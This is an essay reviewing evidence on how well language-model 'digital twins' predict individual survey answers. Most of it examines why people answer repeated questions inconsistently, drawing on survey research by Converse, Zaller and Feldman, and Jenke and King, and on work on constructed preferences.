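In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) use methods from psychological testing to examine whether a simulation's answers relate to each other, and to other facts about the person, as human answers do. In their first test of individual predictions, on the 17 held-out tasks of Twin-2K-500, their models scored between 67.8% and 72.0%, close to the original result. But most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than chance could produce. When Zhang and Ma instead correlated each person's answers across questions, the correlations were medium to large.

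The models then predicted people's answers to the Big Five inventory from different sets of information. They did best overall with all the available information. They did nearly as well, and occasionally better, with a smaller set chosen because it was closely related to the five traits, and worse with demographic facts alone.

In other experiments, too, the amount of material mattered less than one might expect. Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, and GSS accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Peng and colleagues replaced the 500 answers (about 128,000 characters) with a summary a tenth as long and found no significant difference. Knowing how the woman handled her last two disrupted journeys would probably help the agent with the cancelled flight more than several hundred further answers about her personality.

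Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the predictions afterwards, using some participants' real answers to learn how far off the models were on each question and then adjusting the predictions for the other participants. This fixed the averages but did little to improve the correlations across people on single questions. This kind of correction is also impossible for a question that nobody has answered yet.

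A new question often arises because circumstances have changed, but Zhang and Ma found that describing the circumstances to the models hardly affected the accuracy of their predictions. The models predicted answers from a survey that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, and in some runs the researchers told them the date, the state of the pandemic or the events of the time. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% whatever the researchers supplied, even though the models usually recognised this information when asked about it.

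Language models show a similar weakness when they simulate whole opinion polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared simulated samples with Pew Research Center polls and concluded that the samples estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In a chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) adds that the simulations exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

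In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report another test in which the novelty of the question seems to have mattered. Their simulated poll came within 2.1 points of a real one on approval of President Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result.

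Matching a poll's total is a lenient test of individual prediction. If a simulation overstates support for a policy by 12.8 points, it must be wrong about at least 12.8% of the people it represents. But it could get the total right and still be wrong about many of them, if its errors in each direction cancelled out.

### Whether people are more consistent when more is at stake

People make most serious decisions only once, so researchers can rarely see whether someone would decide the same way again. They can instead pay people for small choices and repeat those choices, or ask repeatedly about hypothetical serious ones.

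In the Stanford games, participants could earn a bonus of up to $10, yet their choices were less consistent than their answers to the General Social Survey, where no money was involved. Small sums evidently don't guarantee consistency. But the games were also less familiar than the survey questions, and a participant's best choice could depend on what she expected a stranger to do. Both differences may have made the choices less consistent.

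A hypothetical question in Twin-2K-500 describes a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, both the first time and on the retest, but only 4% of their simulations did. Zhang and Ma found refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% in five other models.

The steady 45% is very weak evidence about whether individuals made the same choice twice. The same people may have refused on both occasions, or many may have changed their minds in each direction. Anywhere from 10% to almost 100% of people could have repeated their choice and produced the same two totals.

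Given the totals, the simulations can have matched between 51% and about 59% of people. The higher figure requires that every simulation that refused belonged to a person who also refused. Predicting that everybody would accept would have matched 55%. So on the one question in the set where the person's own life is at stake, two hours of personal information can have improved the prediction by four points at most.

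To measure how consistent people are in serious choices, researchers have to give the same people the same choice several times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants faced the same scenarios in ten sessions over two weeks, in varying order. On the scenarios the researchers classed as controversial, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, with wide differences between individuals. They changed more often on decisions they found difficult and took longer over.

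A later study by some of the same researchers had similar results. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues asked more than 400 people to make kidney choices over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to a repeated scenario about 6% to 20% of the time.

These rates are similar to the 12% of answers that changed on the two-answer GSS questions, and mostly lower than Jenke and King's 23%. The kidney scenarios resemble Jenke and King's questions in form, since both ask people to choose between two lists of attributes. The seriousness of the subject may have made people more careful. But participants who saw a scenario for the tenth time may also have remembered their earlier answers, or settled on a rule such as always choosing the younger patient. The choices were also hypothetical, so they did not affect any real patient.

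Research on medical treatment comes closer to real decisions, because some of the people who answer are seriously ill. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed 59 articles that had followed people's wishes about care near the end of life. For 24 of them, the review could calculate the proportion of people, or of their stated preferences, that stayed the same. That proportion was above 70% in 17 of the 24.

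So a study could count among the more stable ones even if more than a quarter of its participants had changed their minds. In the Stanford study, about 90% of answers to the question about doctors and dying patients stayed the same after two weeks. This comparison doesn't fairly test whether higher stakes affect consistency, because the medical studies often ran for much longer, and patients' health and knowledge can change in that time.

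No study here varies the stakes while keeping the question, the interval and the people the same, so the effect of stakes alone is unknown. But the evidence does rule out the assumption that people who waver on surveys will be firm about anything important.

In the medical studies, people's choices were more stable when they had had reason to think about them. Hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients were generally more consistent than older people without serious illness, and so were patients who had taken part in advance care planning, in which people discuss and record their wishes for future treatment. Planning may have helped them settle their views, or people with settled views may have been more willing to plan. People also changed their minds less often about refusing treatment than about requesting it. Healthy people who have never thought about life support are therefore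 the most likely to change their answers, and they will also have left no written wishes for a model to work from.

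## Why people answer the same question differently

Patients who had thought about life support gave steadier answers than healthy people who had not. This fits an old suspicion in survey research that people who change their answers never had an opinion to report. At least three other explanations are possible. The woman who said yes to the question about doctors and dying patients, then no when asked again two weeks later, may have a settled opinion that she misreported once. She may have reasons on both sides and have thought of different ones each time. Or chance may affect how she turns an opinion into an answer, so that her answers would vary even with the same reasons in mind.

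People may also answer differently because they have changed their minds. But *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) cites research on people interviewed three or five times, suggesting that almost all changes in their answers are random fluctuation. Most of this work concerns political opinions, because political scientists have long worried about what it would mean for democracy if voters had no real views on policy.

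### People with no opinion

Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same American voters the same policy questions about every two years. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) reported that on a typical question only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. He concluded that much of the electorate had no meaningful opinion on such questions and picked an answer almost at random to oblige the interviewer.

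In its pure form, Converse's model divides people into those who have a fixed opinion and always give it, and those who answer at random. If *s* is the share with a fixed opinion, and the rest are equally likely to take either side, the share who give the same answer twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If that share is thirteen in twenty, or 65%, then *s* is 30%, so seven people in ten would have had no opinion on a typical issue of the day. Zaller and Feldman point out that Converse meant such an extreme claim to apply only to highly abstract issues.

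Converse's best evidence is that stability varied with the subject. People were far more consistent about which party they belonged to than about any policy. Among the policy questions, they were most consistent about school desegregation and fair employment for Black Americans, less so about foreign aid, and least about whether government or private business should handle matters such as housing and utilities. Converse suspected that many of them had never thought about that last question before the interview and would not think about it again until the next one. He also estimated from voting records that about nine in ten members of Congress would take the same side after two years, though he had no repeated interviews with them.

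The figure of thirteen in twenty does not itself show that anybody lacked an opinion. It would be the same if everyone had a leaning and answered in line with it 77% of the time. Converse had a third interview, but that does not help to distinguish the two populations. If a person gives three yes/no answers, either all three match or exactly two of the three pairs differ. The share of people who give the same answer three times therefore follows from how often pairs of answers differ, and the third interview adds nothing. A fourth would:

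| Answers in four interviews | 30% have a fixed opinion, 70% answer at random | Everyone leans 77 to 23 |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 39% | 36% |
| Three to one | 35% | 46% |
| Two to two | 26% | 18% |

### Stable attitudes reported with error

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people with stable attitudes could produce all the instability Converse had found if the questions were vague enough. His model has the same form as classical test theory, except that he took the true score to be an underlying attitude and not just the average of the answers a person would give. The error comes from translating that attitude into one of the answers offered. A woman who approves of doctors ending a life in some cases but not in others has to decide what "incurable" covers before she answers yes or no, and she may decide differently next time.

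If the errors are random, averaging a person's answers to several related questions should partly cancel them. With *k* questions and independent errors of similar size, the typical error in the average is 1/√*k* of the error in a single answer. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder used this method in 2008 and concluded that most people have stable opinions, at least on broad subjects such as economic policy.

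In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) repeated the calculation with 25 economic questions that Americans had answered in both 1992 and 1996. Among respondents in the middle fifth for general political knowledge, answers to a single question correlated at only 0.38 across the four years, but each person's average over all 25 questions correlated at 0.70.

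When participants in Park and colleagues' study filled in the Big Five personality inventory again two weeks later, they gave exactly the same rating to a phrase such as "Is talkative" only 58% of the time. Yet their scores on the five traits correlated at 0.88 between the two sessions. Each score is the average of eight to ten ratings, so its random error should be only about a third as large as the error in one rating. The 58% figure also counts any change in a rating as a mismatch, even though moving from 4 to 5 on one phrase changes a trait score by only about a tenth of a point.

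A simulation may reliably predict that a woman is more extraverted than most people and still be wrong about which number she will tick on a questionnaire. But a stable average does not prove that each answer was an attempt to report a stable attitude. A casino's monthly takings are steady even though every spin of the wheel is random. Freeder and colleagues point out that averaging reduces random variation from any source, including variation in the answers of people who have no opinion on the particular question and merely tend to guess in one direction.

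They also mention two facts that are hard to explain by measurement error alone. Answers to some single questions, such as which party a person identifies with, are as stable as an average over 25 policy questions. Political elites also answer identical questions much more consistently than the general public does.

### Knowing where the parties stand

If vague wording causes the instability, the answers of well-informed and badly informed people should be about equally unstable, since both groups read the same words. Earlier researchers compared the two groups using quizzes on general political knowledge and found differences in stability that ranged from substantial to almost none. Freeder and colleagues measured whether people knew which party held which position on an issue, a more specific kind of knowledge that Converse had called knowing "what goes with what."

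The researchers used American and British surveys that asked people to place themselves, and then the parties or candidates, on the same scale. They counted a person as knowing an issue if she put the two sides in the right order in both interviews. To reduce measurement error, they averaged each person's answers to four economic questions, then correlated the averages over time. The correlation was 0.82 among people who had placed the parties or candidates correctly on all four issues, and 0.34 among those who had not done so on any. For this second group, averaging over more questions hardly helped.

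Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers across issues and found that people were about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue if they knew where the parties stood on it. Knowledgeable people were therefore not more consistent simply because they answered more carefully.

This is good evidence that much of the instability lies in people's opinions and not only in the questions, but it isn't conclusive, because vague wording might trouble some people more than others. Someone who hasn't heard the parties argue about government services, for example, will have to guess what a question about them means. Freeder and colleagues reply that understanding a question should make people's answers more stable whatever view they take. But on most issues, the people with stable views were those who knew their party's position and agreed with it. People who knew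 the position but disagreed with it in the first interview often gave quite different answers later.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because the people who seem to disagree with their party include some who gave the wrong answer by accident. Suppose that 80% of informed partisans firmly share their party's view, the other 20% firmly reject it, and everyone gives the wrong answer by accident one time in ten. In the first interview, 26% will seem to disagree with their party, nearly a third of them by accident. In the second, 88% of those who seemed to agree will repeat their answer, but only 65% of those who seemed to disagree will, even though everyone's attitude is equally firm.

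Freeder and colleagues estimate that about 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. Most of their interviews were years apart, so some of the instability may come from people changing their minds. Answers were more stable in their own panel, where interviews were less than four months apart, and respondents' knowledge made less difference to stability.

People can also be consistent without knowing what the parties think. Even those who could not place the parties correctly had moderately stable views on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools. The question about doctors and dying patients is probably similar, because people can answer it from their religion or from what they saw when a parent died. In the Stanford study, about 90% of participants gave the same answer to it twice.

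### Conflicting reasons

In Zaller and Feldman's theory, most people have reasons for favouring either side of most issues, which they call "considerations". When an interviewer asks a question, a person recalls some of these, partly by chance, though recent thoughts are more likely to come up. She then bases her answer on their average. Zaller and Feldman reject both the idea that unstable answers come from people with nothing to say and the idea that a single true attitude lies behind them.

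In 1987, researchers interviewed a teacher twice. In May the teacher emphatically wanted more government spending, saying the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts, saying government had grown too big, and did not mention the schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt either time.

The theory explains how people's answers can vary while their underlying leaning stays the same. Suppose that 80% of a woman's considerations favour yes. If she answers from one consideration drawn at random, she will say yes 80% of the time, and two of her answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If she draws three independently and goes with the majority, she will say yes about 90% of the time, and two of her answers will differ about 19% of the time. If she draws five, they will differ about 11% of the time. People who know or care more about an issue should therefore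 be more consistent, since they have more considerations to draw on when they answer.

To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman had interviewers ask people what came to mind as they answered questions about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. Some people described their thoughts just after answering. Others talked about what the question's main phrases meant to them before answering. About three-quarters of the second group showed some sign of conflict, such as making remarks on both sides of an issue.

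A month later the interviewers asked again. Among people whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly balanced, 50% to 63% gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue and the method. Among those whose remarks all pointed the same way, 73% to 96% did. Each evenly balanced group had only 7 to 16 people.

This evidence may be circular. A man who says yes in May and no in June, and explains himself each time, will give conflicting explanations whatever made him change. That could account for some of the result among people who described their thoughts after answering. The relationship was weaker among those who described their thoughts first, which Zaller and Feldman attribute to errors in classifying the remarks. They also found that conflict within a single interview hardly predicted whether a person would change their answer, and they infer that people usually see only one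 side at a time, like the teacher. But the finding would also make sense if people gave reasons to fit their answers.

Experiments that change what people have in mind give stronger support. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, 73% were willing. In other research they cite, earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue important to them, and did not affect other people's answers.

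These experiments show that a new thought can change an answer, but not how much this contributes when people answer the same questionnaire differently the second time. A change in considerations also doesn't explain every case. One woman in the 1987 study raised similar points on both sides in each interview, but opposed guaranteed jobs in the first and supported them in the second. Zaller and Feldman suggest that she in effect "tossed a mental coin".

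Zaller later reconsidered the book in which he developed the theory. He still thought its core was sound, but felt it understated the force of opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words for a survey.

### Asking again within minutes

Jenke and King think that much of the instability comes from a fourth source, which they call "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning that people are variable by nature. Their attention wanders, they remember different things, and their brain activity fluctuates. On this view, a person can have a real preference, understand a well-written question, and still answer it differently the second time.

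Jenke and King's main evidence comes from the surveys in which an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer within minutes, usually when choosing between two invented political candidates. They then tried to reduce the instability by removing its supposed causes.

They first tested the effect of wording in four experiments, comparing older questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of election surveys, with versions that experts had improved. Two of the improved questions produced slightly more instability and two somewhat less, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But each experiment had only 106 to 120 respondents, according to Jenke and King's *Supplementary Appendix* (2026), so the researchers could have missed a ten-percentage-point drop in instability from better wording.

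Jenke and King next tested whether people change their answers because different considerations come to mind each time. If so, showing people the same prompt before each asking should make them more consistent. They gave some respondents material about candidates' age, personal qualities, race or gender both times, and found almost no effect on instability.

The prompts did not have the same effect both times. The age prompt changed the share choosing Candidate A by 11 percentage points the first time and by almost nothing the second time, while the gender prompt had a clear effect only the second time. Respondents may therefore have had different considerations in mind on the two occasions, despite seeing the same prompt, so the result may not be the evidence against Zaller and Feldman that it appears to be.

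How often people change their answers depends heavily on the question. Jenke and King randomly assigned people to answer one of several widely used survey questions twice. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question that asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale between tougher environmental regulation and less of a burden on business. People changed their answers more often on questions that took longer to read and answer.

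If people had picked points at random on the seven-point scale, 86% of their answers would have changed, compared with the 53% that did. Even a move from 3 to 4 counts as a change on this scale, so part of the increase comes from having more answers to choose from, and only part from the difficulty of the question.

People also answered less consistently when they read quickly. When they chose between two candidates after about two seconds, roughly half chose differently the next time, as they would by tossing a coin. Among people who took ten seconds, about 22% chose differently, and the share was about the same among those who took longer. Slow readers might differ from fast ones in other ways, so Jenke and King also set time limits at random. About 50% chose differently with a two-second limit, and 26% with a six-second limit.

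So some people answer inconsistently because they haven't read the question. Jenke and King also found that people who said they were very preoccupied with matters such as money, health or a partner spent almost five seconds less on the candidates. Their instability was 13 percentage points higher than the 21% among people who were not preoccupied at all. A simulation built from an interview about someone's life might show that she worries about money, but not whether she was worrying about it when she filled in the form.

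Even attentive people may take in different things each time. Jenke and King used webcams to track where 609 people looked as they compared the candidates on two occasions. Most people's eyes followed quite different paths each time, and the more the paths differed, the more likely people were to change their answer. To check how much of the difference came from the equipment, the researchers had it track a video of one person's eyes twice. Those two tracks were much closer together than a typical respondent's.

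The eye-tracking result supports Zaller and Feldman as much as it supports Jenke and King. A woman who reads about a candidate's education the first time and his party the second has different reasons in mind, and may be answering sensibly each time. Jenke and King accept that shifting considerations can contribute to what they call stochasticity, but this makes their fourth explanation very broad. They quote Zaller and Feldman's complaint that "measurement error" had become a name for variation nobody could explain, and "intrinsic stochasticity" could easily become another. To show that it is more than that, they need a case in which people's answers vary while their information and reasons stay the same.

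### Votes for a candidate with known odds

Jenke and King tried to create such a case by telling people exactly what to believe. In the first experiment, respondents voted in an election for four offices, each with a Candidate A and a Candidate B. Jenke and King told them that for every office there was a three in four chance that A was better for them and the country, and a one in four chance that B was. Respondents knew nothing else about the candidates or the offices.

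Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should vote for A whenever A is more likely than not to be better. If the probability that A is better is 75%, she should vote for A four times, and she can expect to be right 75% of the time. But 45% of respondents voted inconsistently. Jenke and King ran eight studies of this general kind, and on average about half of the respondents voted inconsistently.

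Economists often describe inconsistent choice with a random utility model. Here, a person's estimate of π fluctuates slightly before each decision, and she chooses whichever candidate looks better at that moment. Small fluctuations will change her choice when π is close to one half, but not when it is three-quarters. Jenke and King argue that telling people the odds should leave little room for such fluctuations, so the inconsistency must come from how people decide.

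They favour another model, probability matching, in which a person who believes that A is better with probability π votes for A with probability π. Two of her votes will then differ with probability 2π(1 − π), which is the formula for response instability with π in place of *p*. If π is three-quarters, this is 37.5%.

Probability matching, or choosing each option as often as it is likely to be right, is a poor strategy. If A is the right choice with probability π, a voter who matches is right with probability π² + (1 − π)². When π is 75%, that comes to 62.5%, compared with 75% for someone who always votes for A. Yet Jenke and King cite research that has found matching in thousands of people and in animals including bees, fish and pigeons.

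If people choose each survey answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it, they can be inconsistent even when they have a preference and understand the question. A woman who is 87% sure that one candidate is better would choose that candidate 87% of the time. If asked twice, she would contradict herself 23% of the time, which is the average across Jenke and King's surveys.

### Other reasons to split a vote

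To test whether people split their votes because they misunderstood the odds, Jenke and King asked them to state the odds before voting in two of the experiments. In one, people who answered wrong saw the instructions again in different words, and everyone saw a reminder of the odds with each vote. Many people still split their votes. They could probably repeat the odds correctly, but may not have worked out that voting for A every time was the best strategy.

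Some people may have split their votes on purpose. The votes were for four separate offices, so a cautious voter might not want to give all of them to candidates she knew nothing about. Or she might reason that if A is better three times in four, then B is probably better for one of the four offices and should get one vote. That would be a mistake about probability, since she can't know which office it is, but the split would be deliberate rather than random.

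In a classroom demonstration, Jenke and King tell an audience that Candidate A has a 70% chance of being better in each of ten elections, and ask who would vote for A all ten times. Usually only a few people raise their hands. When the others explain how they would vote, they describe something close to probability matching, which here means voting for A about seven times. They can explain this plan in advance, which suggests that they are varying their choices knowingly.

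The distinction matters for prediction. Someone who plans to give B exactly one of her four votes will do so every time, while someone who matches at random will do so in 42% of cases. Jenke and King report what share of people voted inconsistently, but not how many voted three to one, which would help to tell the two groups apart. A planner may also be perfectly consistent when she has only one choice to make, like the woman with the cancelled flight, who can't take the expensive seat three times and the cheap one once.

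The experiments with two votes instead of four may have another problem. In one, the better candidate had a nine in ten chance. Probability matching would make only 18% of people vote inconsistently at those odds, but Jenke and King report rates of at least 45% in all eight studies. According to the supplementary appendix, the researchers swapped the candidates' odds between the two votes, with other questions in between. This may explain the high rates, because a respondent who didn't notice the swap and voted for Candidate A both times would have followed the odds once and gone against them once.

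Another of the eight studies asked respondents to read descriptions of two candidates and divide ten votes between them as they wished, which does not measure inconsistency in the ordinary sense. The instructions that Jenke and King quote did not mention odds. Someone who gave seven votes to one candidate and three to the other may just have been expressing how much she preferred the first, and might have divided the votes the same way the next day.

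Giving people only the odds that a candidate is better may also make them less consistent than real information would. In one experiment, respondents who saw only the odds were less consistent than those who saw the same two described candidates for all four offices. This suggests that the inconsistency comes partly from the artificial task, since voters rarely know those odds and nothing else.

In Jenke and King's ordinary candidate questions, people were less consistent when the two candidates were alike, as one would expect if similar candidates are harder to choose between. Yet about 20% changed their answer even when the candidates differed in party, race, gender, age, education and personal qualities. Jenke and King argue that such different candidates should be easy to choose between, but they may not be. A voter may like one candidate's party and the other's character, and two candidates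 who differ in all these respects give her more to weigh up than two who differ in one.

The experiments are good evidence that wording alone does not explain why people change their answers within minutes. They don't show how much of the remaining variation is random. Much of it could come from hurried reading, close decisions and deliberate vote-splitting.

### Familiar questions and invented ones

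The four explanations can all be true of different people, or of the same person on different questions. Occasional mistakes may be enough to explain most of the instability on familiar questions. On the two-answer questions in the Stanford study, about 12% of answers changed over two weeks. The same share would change if everybody had a firm view but ticked the wrong box about one time in sixteen. To produce Jenke and King's 23%, people would have to make a mistake more than one time in eight. That rate is hard to believe for slips with the mouse, but more plausible for people who have skimmed a table of facts about two strangers.

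In the kidney experiments, people changed their answers more often on decisions they found difficult, and took longer over them. Careless reading would normally make people faster, so conflicting reasons better explain the changes. But those participants, like Jenke and King's, had to form a preference from a short list of facts, with no past experience of the people described.

The woman choosing between the ceremony and the cheaper flight is less likely to answer at random than someone choosing between invented candidates. She knows her sister and what else the money would pay for, and she would presumably think about it for more than ten seconds. But she has strong reasons on each side, and her answer could depend on whether she has just looked at the wedding invitation or at her bank balance.

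## Whether inconsistency shows there was no answer to predict

The woman said that the law should let doctors end the life of a patient with an incurable disease, and two weeks later she said that it should not. One reaction is that a model predicting her yes had nothing to be right about, because she had no answer until the form asked for one. In steps, the reasoning is:

1. Researchers asked her the same question twice in the same relevant circumstances, and she answered differently.
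2. If there had been a determinate answer, the same circumstances would have produced it both times.
3. So there was no determinate answer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to resist it has to find fault with one of them.

### Were the circumstances the same?

No two occasions are exactly alike. Jenke and King mention that the human body replaces 1.2% of its cells every day, so the woman had, in a literal sense, changed slightly by the second survey. If every such difference were relevant, nobody could ever be asked a question twice in the same circumstances, and the argument could never apply. But suppose that only the wording mattered. The circumstances would then be the same even for a woman who had nursed her dying father between the two surveys, and we would have to conclude from her change of mind that she had no opinion before, which is absurd.

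Jenke and King use a standard between these extremes. They require that no "material change", by which they mainly mean new information that alters what the question means, has given the respondent a reason to answer differently. Their own surveys almost certainly meet this standard, since they repeated questions within minutes, and many answers still changed. A gap of two weeks is less certain to meet it. As Zaller and Feldman note, two interviews alone are not enough to distinguish a real change of attitude from random fluctuation.

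The case is more awkward if she was thinking about different things each time. Suppose that in early June she remembered her father's last weeks, and two weeks later she remembered a doctor who had lied to her. Neither memory was new information, so by Jenke and King's standard nothing material had changed. Yet each memory gave her a reason for her answer. If her state of mind is part of the circumstances, the circumstances differed, and she may have had a definite answer on each day.

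A defender of the argument can fairly reply that if her answer depended on which memory came up first, it is a fact about that morning and hardly one about her. But this shows at most that no single answer held for the whole fortnight. An agent that had to act on one particular morning might still have had a correct answer to predict.

### Would a determinate answer have come out twice?

Even if the circumstances really were the same, premise 2 depends on the assumption that a person with a determinate answer always gives it. Some participants in the Stanford study contradicted themselves even on whether their mother had worked while they were growing up, a question with a factual answer. Jenke and King compare a survey to a CT scan. Even a perfect scanner would produce two different images of the same patient, because the heart pumps and the lungs move. The difference between the images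 wouldn't mean that there was no fact about whether the patient had a tumour.

These examples show that people can contradict themselves about a determinate fact, but not that opinions are facts of that kind. An old payslip could settle whether somebody's mother had a job, but no document could settle whether the woman favours the law.

Jenke and King assume by definition that there is an answer to predict. They define a respondent's preference as a fixed but unobserved state that indicates which of two options is better for her. She is unsure which is better, and if she chooses each option as often as she thinks it likely to be the better one, she will sometimes contradict herself while her preference stays the same. Nothing, including inconsistency, could show that a preference is missing, because under this definition every respondent prefers exactly one of the two options, with no allowance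 for ties or for options too different to compare. This is also an unusual sense of "preference", since a voter's neighbours might know better than she does which candidate would be good for her.

Even if the argument succeeded, there could still be something to predict. The woman might have a 60% chance of saying yes on any ordinary morning. That would be a definite fact about her, and it would differ from the corresponding fact about her brother. She would then contradict herself 48% of the time when asked on two such mornings, so a yes followed by a no would be unsurprising.

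A more careful version of the argument would say only that people who have a determinate answer usually give it. A contradiction is then evidence that someone lacks one, and how strong that evidence is depends on how common such people are. Suppose that one person in ten has no answer and tosses a coin each time, while the other nine have an answer but tick the wrong box 4% of the time. About 12% of people will contradict themselves on a retest, which is the rate on the two-answer questions in the Stanford study. Only 42% of those people tossed a coin, and the rest had an answer but ticked the wrong box once. The retest will also miss half of the coin-tossers, who will give the same answer twice by luck.

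### Four things a model might be predicting

The simplest thing to predict is the answer she gives on one occasion. She ticked yes in early June, and her later no doesn't change that. It shows only that the facts about her that stayed the same over the fortnight, such as her religion and upbringing, did not determine both answers. A model would also have needed some information about each day to be sure of predicting both correctly.

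Her response propensity is her chance of saying yes across the many occasions on which she could be asked. If that chance was the same both times, one yes and one no show little more than that it was neither zero nor 100%. It is nearly impossible to measure for one person and one question. Even if she answered a hundred times and forgot each answer before the next, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

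A person's underlying attitude is meant to explain her answers. If she answers the same question yes once and no once, she could have a stable attitude for or against, either of which she misreported once. She could also be consistently torn, or have no attitude at all. Her answers rule out only a stable attitude, clearly for or against, that she always reports correctly.

Zaller and Feldman give the example of Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed for a book on equality. Sartori was torn over whether the government should guarantee people an income. He thought most of the rich did not deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. Someone who knew both of these views would know a good deal about his attitudes but still couldn't say whether he supported the policy. Zaller and Feldman argue that most people, like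 Sartori, have no ready-made attitude as specific as a survey question requires.

A model might instead try to predict the judgement the woman would reach if she had the facts and thought them over. Two quick answers provide very little evidence about that judgement. She might waver on a web form yet reach the same conclusion whenever she considered the matter seriously, or her conclusion might depend on whichever thought came to her first. To find out, a researcher would have to get her to think it through twice from a fresh start, but her memory of the first time would prevent this.

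The indirect evidence is mixed. Hurried answers were less consistent in Jenke and King's surveys, but in the kidney experiments people changed their slower decisions more often. Neither set of studies asked anyone to reflect at length, so they don't show whether an hour's thought would have brought people back to the same judgement.

### Preferences that depend on the method of asking

Psychologists who study decisions have a stronger case for indeterminacy, and it doesn't rely on random wavering. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews experiments in which people contradict themselves in a predictable direction when the researcher changes the method of asking. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where people considered pairs of bets such as these:

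| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips, with a chance of 11 in 12 | 24 chips, with a chance of 1 in 12 |
| Long shot | 79 chips, with a chance of 2 in 12 | 5 chips, with a chance of 10 in 12 |

Each bet would earn the player nine chips on average, with a chip worth 25 cents. People chose the two bets about equally often when asked which they would rather play. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the long shot. Of the people who chose the safer bet, 87% still put a higher price on the long shot.

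Careless slips would not produce this pattern, because they would go in both directions. Judging by the figures, only about one in ten people who chose the long shot put a higher price on the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the sum they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, while people making a choice pay more attention to the odds. In a later experiment, some of the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, which are harder to convert into a price. Reversals fell from 41% with money prizes to 24% with the non-money prizes.

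Choosing between two bets and pricing them can put the bets in opposite orders, and neither method is obviously the right one. This is a problem for the view that people have determinate preferences. Part of the reason for thinking that stones have weights is that a pan balance and a sliding scale will put two stones in the same order. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the methods for measuring them disagree. He concludes that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar options construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list".

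The same thing could happen with the cancelled flight. In another experiment, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. People give more weight to the more important consideration when they choose between options than when they fill in a figure to make the options equal. So if the agent asks the woman which flight she wants, she may say that she wants to be at the ceremony. If it asks how much extra she would pay to be there, she may name a sum that doesn't cover the fare. She could answer each question the same way every time,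 so retesting either one alone would show no inconsistency.

Economists resisted these results. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections, including the suspicion that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, and designed a study to address them, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The penalties may have made people consult preferences they already had, but the result fits constructed preferences equally well, because such penalties would make people consistent whatever they valued.

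A better objection is that pricing is the less reliable method. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this by also offering people a choice between each bet and a sum of cash. In nearly two-thirds of the reversals, people had overpriced the long shot, asking more for it than a sum of cash they preferred to it. Slovic warns that "overpricing" describes only the direction of the mismatch and does not imply that choices show what people truly prefer. This is logically correct, but someone who asks $10 for a bet and would rather have $8 than the bet has reason to call her price a mistake.

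The experiments also test a close choice, between two bets worth the same on average. Nobody would expect similar reversals between either of them and a bet that could only lose. Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. That covers most of the decisions in which someone would want to predict another person's wishes, but many other preferences fall outside it.

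Constructed preferences may not last long either. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted to support a decision as they made it. The shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. People therefore have a baseline that outlasts the decision, and someone looking for a determinate preference might think this baseline is it. But people decided using the shifted preferences, so a prediction based on the woman's baseline would leave out part of what happens to her when she has to choose.

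### Between believing and not believing

Philosophers have asked a similar question about belief. Schwitzgebel argues in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that it is often not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. One of his examples is Antonio, who is sure in some situations, such as during a church service or after the birth of a child, that God exists, and equally sure in others that God does not. Another is a student who knows his neighbour's surname at college and has forgotten it by eighty. For some years in between, he remembers the name in some contexts but not in others, and it would be odd to pick out one moment when he stopped believing that this was his neighbour's name.

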